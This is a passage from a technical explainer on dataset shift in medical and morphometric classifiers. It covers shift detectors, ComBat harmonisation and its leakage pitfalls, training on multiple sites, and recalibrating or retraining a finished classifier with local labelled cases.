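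A hospital often does not know the true diagnoses of new patients until much later, if at all. Shift detectors avoid this problem by comparing only the inputs. Some measure the distance between the old and new data. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the smallest average distance the old data points would have to move to match the new distribution. Another kind is a classifier trained to tell old data from new, much like the probes that identified the scanner. The higher its AUC on held-out cases, the more clearly the two sets differ.

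In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested whether such detectors predict a loss of accuracy. They used PathGen-CLIP, a network trained on 1.6 million pathology image-text pairs. It classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The reference data came from three hospitals that used the same scanner. Two other hospitals each used a different scanner, and half of the images from every hospital contained tumour.

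Every detector flagged both new hospitals. Two distance measures were about 25 times larger than the normal variation within the reference data, and a third was 130 times larger at the first hospital and 270 times larger at the second. The classifier that distinguished old images from new had an AUC twice its baseline. But the network's AUC for tumour fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second, where the third measure had found the larger shift.

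Detectors can flag input changes that don't affect accuracy, because accuracy depends only on changes that move cases across the classifier's boundary. If a new camera adds ten standard deviations to an input with a weight of zero, every detector will flag the change, but the predictions will stay the same. Detectors can also miss changes that lower accuracy. In the tooth example, the noisy camera lowered LDA's accuracy by seven points but raised the standard deviation of length by only about 4%, which a detector that checks one measurement at a time would probably miss in a small sample. The standard deviation of length minus width rose by about 60%, which is much easier to detect.

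Guan and Zhou propose monitoring the network's confidence as well. Their index is twice the average distance between the predicted probability and 0.5, so it is 0 when every predicted probability is 0.5 and 1 when every one is 0 or 1. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where accuracy dropped and rose by about 0.1 at the other.

The evidence for this index is thin. The researchers divided each hospital's images into 20 batches, and all 20 agreed, but batches from one hospital share a scanner and a staining method, so there are in effect two observations.

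The index can also rise when accuracy falls, wrongly suggesting an improvement. In the worked example, added noise lowers accuracy but makes the scores more extreme, which raises the index from 0.68 to 0.72. The blood-cell classifiers were also overconfident on new equipment.

The only direct way to check accuracy on the new cases is to have experts label some of them. With 100 labelled cases, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about four points. That is enough to detect a drop as large as the one on the mammograms, but detecting a loss of five points would take several hundred labelled cases.

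## Ways to reduce the loss

People can reduce the loss by changing how they take measurements, pool data from different sites, train the classifier, or use it once it is finished. The early steps matter most, because no later adjustment can remove noise from a reading. But a hospital that buys a finished classifier cannot control how its developers collected or pooled their data, and often has to work with its own measurements and a few labelled cases.

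### Measuring more consistently

In the vole study, Fox and colleagues recommend using the same equipment for every specimen, photographing each at the same angle, and having one person place all the landmarks. The choice of person matters too, since the experienced operator's data gave far fewer errors than the new operator's. A fixed protocol protects a classifier only as long as its later users follow it. Three-dimensional scans avoid the distortion that tilt causes in a photograph, but they usually cost more and take longer.

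If the work is too much for one person, the operators should each mark the same mix of classes. Suppose one input separates two classes by two standard deviations, and operator B's readings are one standard deviation higher than operator A's. If A marks all the negatives and B all the positives, the classes seem to be three standard deviations apart, and the cross-validated accuracy is 93%. On new specimens marked by either operator alone, the accuracy is 81%. If each operator marks half of each class, the cross-validated accuracy is also 81%, which matches the accuracy on new specimens. The analyst can then subtract each operator's average from their readings, which raises the accuracy to 84%, the same as if the operators' readings did not differ.

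Some landmarks are so hard to place that a study does better without them. In *Sharing is caring?*, Fruciano, Celik and colleagues (2017) made three-dimensional models of 23 kangaroo and wallaby skulls with two laser scanners and a camera, and two operators placed 31 landmarks on each model. When the researchers dropped the seven landmarks that the operators had found hardest to place, the operator's share of the variation in shape fell from 10.2% to 2.3%, and the device's share fell from 5.4% to 2.1%. Repeatability, the share of variation that reflects real differences between specimens, rose from 0.83 to 0.96.

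Small systematic differences between operators and between devices became statistically significant in most comparisons when there was less random error. Fruciano and colleagues think these differences are too small to cause serious problems unless each operator marks up a different population. Dropping the landmarks that are hard to place also fails if the classes differ mainly at those landmarks.

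A high repeatability can be misleading because the ratio rises when specimens differ more from one another, even if the measurement error stays the same, as Collyer and Adams (2024) warn in *Interrogating Random and Systematic Measurement Error in Morphometric Data*. Every skull in the kangaroo study came from a different species. With an error variance of 1, repeatability is 0.96 if the variance between specimens is 24, but only 0.75 if it is 3, as it might be within one species. A pilot test should therefore use specimens as similar to one another as those the classifier has to separate.

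Even a small pilot study gives useful estimates of the measurement noise and the offset between operators. If one operator measures 20 specimens twice, the estimated standard deviation of the noise will typically be within about 16% of the true value. If two operators each measure the same 20 specimens once, the estimated offset between them will typically be off by about a third of the noise's standard deviation.

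Messer et al. (2021), in *Measurement error using a SeeMaLab structured light 3D scanner*, recommend a pilot study after having to discard three of 31 landmarks in a study of 22 grey seal skulls. They noticed only after collecting all the data that the stand had partly hidden one of the three. Two people each scanned every skull and placed landmarks on both sets of scans. Differences between the people scanning accounted for 0.7% of the variation in shape, and differences between the people placing landmarks accounted for 2.6%. Several people can therefore share the scanning if one person places the landmarks. For the same reason, Shearer and colleagues advise laboratories to share scans instead of landmarks. They add that operators make fewer errors if they agree on a protocol beforehand.

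Averaging repeated readings reduces noise. In the worked example with one input, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%. Averaging four such readings cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises accuracy to 81%. Averaging one operator's readings does not remove errors caused by that operator's habits, because those errors are the same each time.

An analyst can sometimes remove an error after measurement if its direction is known. In the salmon study, the bending of live fish in photographs was a major source of variation. Moccetti and colleagues removed this variation by using four landmarks that normally lie in a straight line. Such a correction also removes any real difference between the classes in the same direction.

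### Harmonising data from several sites

If the data already exist, an analyst can try to remove the differences between sites statistically. The most widely used method in brain imaging is ComBat, which statisticians originally developed for gene expression data. According to *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging*, it needs the measurements, the site of each scan, and any covariates whose effects it should keep, such as age and sex. For each variable, it models a person's reading y as

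y = α + xβ + σ(γ + δe)

Here α is the overall mean, xβ is the effect of the covariates, and σ is the variable's standard deviation around them. The site adds an offset γ and multiplies the random variation e by a scale δ, both expressed in units of σ. ComBat first estimates α, β and σ from all the sites together and standardises each reading:

z = (y − α − xβ) / σ

Suppose the variable is the thickness of one region of the brain's cortex. If the model expects 2.5 mm for someone of a given age and sex, and σ is 0.2 mm, a reading of 2.9 mm has a z of 2.

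Next, ComBat estimates the site's offset and scale for each variable from the mean and spread of z at that site. Say that the site has scanned 25 people, with a mean z of 0.9 for this region and a scale of 1.25. The estimated offset is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.25/√25, or 0.25. ComBat therefore shrinks it towards the site's average offset across all variables:

γ* = (τ²γ̂ + (δ²/n)γ̄) / (τ² + δ²/n)

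Here γ̂ is the offset estimated for this region, γ̄ is the average offset over all regions, τ is the standard deviation of the offsets between regions, and n is the number of people. If γ̄ is 0.5 and τ is 0.25, γ̂ and γ̄ get equal weight and γ* is 0.7. With 225 people, γ* would be 0.86, because the region's own data would be more reliable. ComBat shrinks the scale in a similar way to give δ*, which stays at 1.25 in this example.

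Finally, it removes the offset and scale and converts the result back to millimetres:

y* = σ(z − γ*)/δ* + α + xβ

The reading of 2.9 mm becomes 2.71 mm. Shrinkage matters most at small sites, because an unshrunk offset estimated from only three people would typically be wrong by more than half a standard deviation.

ComBat adjusts each variable separately, so it does not correct changes in the correlations between variables. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* proposes an extension, CovBat, to correct them. The tooth example shows why CovBat may be needed. The noisy camera increased the variance of both length and width from 1 to 1.1, so ComBat would divide both measurements by about 1.05. Almost every tooth would stay on the same side of the boundary, and plain LDA's accuracy would remain about 67%.

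### Classes unevenly spread over sites

ComBat can lower accuracy if the proportion of each class differs between sites. Suppose two sites measure in exactly the same way, and the classes have means of 0 and 2 on one input. If 90% of the cases at site A are positive, compared with 10% at site B, the average reading is 1.8 at A and 0.2 at B. If an analyst mistakes this difference for a site effect and subtracts each site's average, the gap between the class means shrinks from 2 to 0.72. A classifier trained on the adjusted data is then 62% accurate, compared with 84% without the adjustment.

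Telling the software each case's class lets it estimate the site offsets while keeping the class difference. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that this can make later tests overstate the evidence for a difference. If one batch has one case from group A and five from group B, and another batch has the reverse, only comparisons within a batch give information about the group difference. They carry as much information as a comparison of 3.3 cases with 3.3. A later test that ignores the batches treats the adjusted data as an ordinary sample of six against six, which overstates the evidence by a factor of 1.8. In a large sample with the same imbalance, such a test at the 5% level would find a difference between identical groups about 14% of the time.

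Adding cases does not help, because the factor depends only on the imbalance. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random numbers in samples of 12, 120 and 1,200. They also reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version. They found 2,011 genes that differed significantly when they adjusted the data with ComBat before testing each gene, but only 11 when they included the batches in the test itself.

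*Simulating ComBat* found the same problem in simulated DNA data with 48 samples. An unbalanced design produced about 109,000 false positives on average, compared with about 5,600 when samples were assigned to batches at random. Even a balanced design gave p-values that were too low, averaging 0.41 instead of the correct 0.5. With random assignment, leaving the groups out of the model almost removed the error.

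For a classifier, supplying the class labels to the harmonisation software also causes leakage. The software uses the test cases' labels to shift each site's readings, which puts information about their classes into the inputs, but those labels are unknown in real use. According to *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), this leakage drives ComBat's apparent improvements when the classes are unevenly spread across sites. The paper proposes PrettYharmonize, which harmonises each new case several times, assuming a different class each time, and predicts the real class from the small differences between the results. It performed about as well as the methods with leakage.

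Measuring some of the same specimens at both sites avoids the problem, because a difference between two readings of one specimen can't come from its class. This works even when each site has only one class, a case that no statistical correction of the pooled data can handle. Cardini's team had to abandon its skull study because it lacked such specimens.

### Harmonisation at new sites

Standard ComBat adjusts all the sites together, so adding a hospital changes the adjusted data the classifier was trained on. In *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites*, Xin, Gardner and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping the overall mean (α), covariate effects (β) and residual standard deviation (σ) from the original sites and estimating only the new site's offset and scale. They tested the method on brain scans of 505 people from 64 sites, each with 3 to 20 people,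 leaving out one site at a time. The adjusted readings were close to those from running ComBat on all 64 sites, even when the new site had fewer than five people.

Xin and colleagues then predicted the thickness of 62 brain regions from age, sex and diagnosis, and the predictions for a new site were more accurate after harmonisation. Part of this gain follows from the method itself, because harmonisation subtracts the site's average deviation from the thickness that age, sex and diagnosis predict. The gain does not show that a classifier would diagnose more patients correctly. The method also used the diagnoses of people at the new site, which a diagnostic classifier is supposed to supply. In another experiment the researchers estimated the site's offset from healthy volunteers only, and a hospital could do the same.

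ComBat showed no benefit in other tests. In the liver audit, it did not make the feature-based classifiers clearly better than the network. On tissue slides from new hospitals, Pritha and colleagues found that it lowered the AUC for tumour from 0.977 to 0.933 with Phikon and from 0.957 to 0.921 with Phikon-v2, and left it unchanged with DINOv2. They do not explain the drop. It may have occurred because the proportion of tumour patches differed between hospitals, so the adjustment removed part of the real difference between tumour and other patches.

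The blood-cell results fit this explanation, because adjusting for the average cell helped only when the adjustment gave each cell type equal weight. Sharma and Tapadiva found that this version achieved 61% of the gain possible with the true labels. It helped on average even with 16 cells, but they recommend more than 32. Harmonisation therefore seems to work best when the new site differs mainly by an offset and has a similar mix of classes, or when the method allows for a different mix.

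### Training for variety

Training on several sites helps a classifier learn to give less weight to inputs that vary between sites. Suppose that two uncorrelated inputs each separate the classes by two standard deviations. At other sites the second input has a random offset, with a standard deviation twice as large as the input's own, while the first is unaffected. A linear classifier trained at one site weights the inputs equally, and its accuracy is 92% at that site and averages 79% at others. One trained on many sites gives the second input a fifth of the weight of the first, and its accuracy is 88% at the original site and averages 86% at new ones.

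When training images come from several sites, the number of sites matters more than the number of images. Two sites provide only one between-site difference per input, however many images they supply, and that is a poor guide to how much a third site will differ. Each site also has to contribute images of every class, or the classifier may learn to recognise the site instead of the class.

Augmentation is a substitute for training on images from extra sites. Software randomly changes the contrast, sharpness or noise of the training images to imitate other scanners. For a linear classifier, adding independent noise to the training data has the same effect on average as ridge regularisation, which made LDA more accurate on teeth from the noisy camera. Augmentation works only if the simulated changes resemble the real ones. In Sharma and Tapadiva's study, simulated changes of stain barely affected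 the DinoBloom networks, but real images from another scanner led to large losses of accuracy.

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the scanner from the main network's representation of each image. A second network learns to identify the scanner from that representation, while the main network learns to make this harder. If the disease is more common in images from one scanner, this can also remove information about the disease. For example, suppose 90% of the images from scanner A and 10% of those from scanner B are positive. If the representations from the two scanners have exactly the same distribution, any classifier that uses them will label the same share of images positive for both. Its error rate, averaged over the two scanners, will then be at least 40%, however good the images are.

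On the liver scans, Pritha and colleagues tested augmentation, adversarial training, and a version of the network that used more types of image. They measured the results on scanners that were not in the training data, using C, the within-scanner ranking measure from their audit.

| Training method | C on new scanners | Change from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.646 | |
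| Adversarial training | 0.640 | −0.006 |
| Augmentation | 0.609 | −0.037 |
| More types of image | 0.562 | −0.084 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Each network learned from only two scanners, which made this a hard test for methods that rely on variety. Averaging the network's scores with those of a feature-based classifier raised C by 0.034 to 0.680, but the researchers designed this combination after seeing the other results, and the gain could be due to chance. A variant reached 0.687, but they do not count it because they chose its feature-based classifier after seeing the test results.

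These results agree with an influential 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Pritha and colleagues summarise it as finding that special methods for new sites rarely beat ordinary training on the pooled data when researchers choose each method's settings without using results from the test site. Using those results to choose settings can easily create an apparent gain. If ten settings are equally good but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will on average score three points too high.

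Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that shortcuts often still work in the benchmarks' test data. If so, the benchmarks may also favour ordinary training. Ordinary training on data from many sites is the sensible default, but special methods could still help at sites where the shortcuts fail.

### Adjusting the finished classifier

A hospital can adjust a classifier's output without changing its weights. Recalibration replaces the log-odds s with

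a + b·s

The hospital fits a and b to local cases with known classes, where a corrects predictions that are all too high or all too low, and b corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The table shows this correction applied to the earlier worked example, in which accuracy is 84% under the original conditions.

| Change in the new readings | a | b | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
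|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 81% | 84% |
| All readings doubled | −1 | 0.5 | 81% | 84% |
| All readings halved | 2 | 2 | 74% | 84% |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 76% | 76% |

Recalibration makes the probabilities correct in all four situations, but it restores accuracy only after a change of offset or scale. Noise changes the order of the cases, and recalibration with a positive b can't restore the original order. With several inputs, recalibration also can't fully correct offsets that differ from one case to the next, such as those caused by a tooth's tilt.

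A hospital that needs only decisions, not probabilities, can just choose a new threshold. In the worked example, a threshold midway between the class means of ten local positives and ten local negatives comes within one percentage point of the best accuracy. When one patient in ten has the disease, finding ten positives means labelling about 100 patients. Estimating a and b takes more data. With 100 labelled cases, split equally between the classes, the standard error is about 0.2 for b and 0.3 for a. An error of 0.3 in a is enough to turn a prediction of 50% into one of 57%.

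The local cases have to come from the new equipment. When Sharma and Tapadiva rescaled their classifiers' confidence, which corresponds to fitting b alone, the original data hardly helped. Using the labels of the new datasets reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.07, only slightly better than the 0.09 they got with 32 labelled cells. Correcting only for a change in class proportions lowered the scores in all 18 of their tests, because the images had changed too.

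Changing the threshold can greatly improve accuracy. In the liver audit, a threshold chosen with local labels nearly doubled accuracy for cirrhosis on scanner B1, though this gain may be somewhat overestimated if the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same patients.

Adjusting the threshold can't make up for a worse ranking of patients. The pneumonia detector trained on children in Guangzhou missed every case in Vietnam, where its AUC was 0.742. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a threshold chosen for Vietnam could catch 90% of the cases there, but it would also flag about 64% of the children without pneumonia. Under the same assumption, catching 90% of the cases in Guangzhou, where the AUC was 0.976, would mean flagging about 6% of the children without pneumonia.

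Retraining can recover accuracy that recalibration cannot, because it changes the weights. When the correlation between tooth length and width falls from 0.95 to zero, plain LDA's accuracy drops to 58%, and changing the threshold cannot improve it. Retraining raises it to 73%. With the noisy camera, retraining raises accuracy only from 67% to 69%, because the noise itself causes most of that loss.

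Retraining from scratch needs far more labelled cases than choosing a new threshold. According to the formula for LDA's expected error, a classifier whose best possible accuracy is 84% needs about eight labelled cases per variable to get within three percentage points of it, or about 80 cases for 10 variables and 310 for 40. With fewer cases, it is safer to add them to the original training data or to retrain only part of the classifier. Pritha and colleagues added 5 to 40 labelled examinations from the new scanner to the training data of their feature-based classifier, which improved its results, most clearly on scanners A and B1.

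A hospital can't use the same labelled cases to adjust a classifier and to get a fair estimate of its accuracy afterwards. A hospital with 100 labelled cases, half of them positive, could use 20 to set the threshold and the other 80 to test it. The estimated accuracy would then have a standard error of about four percentage points.
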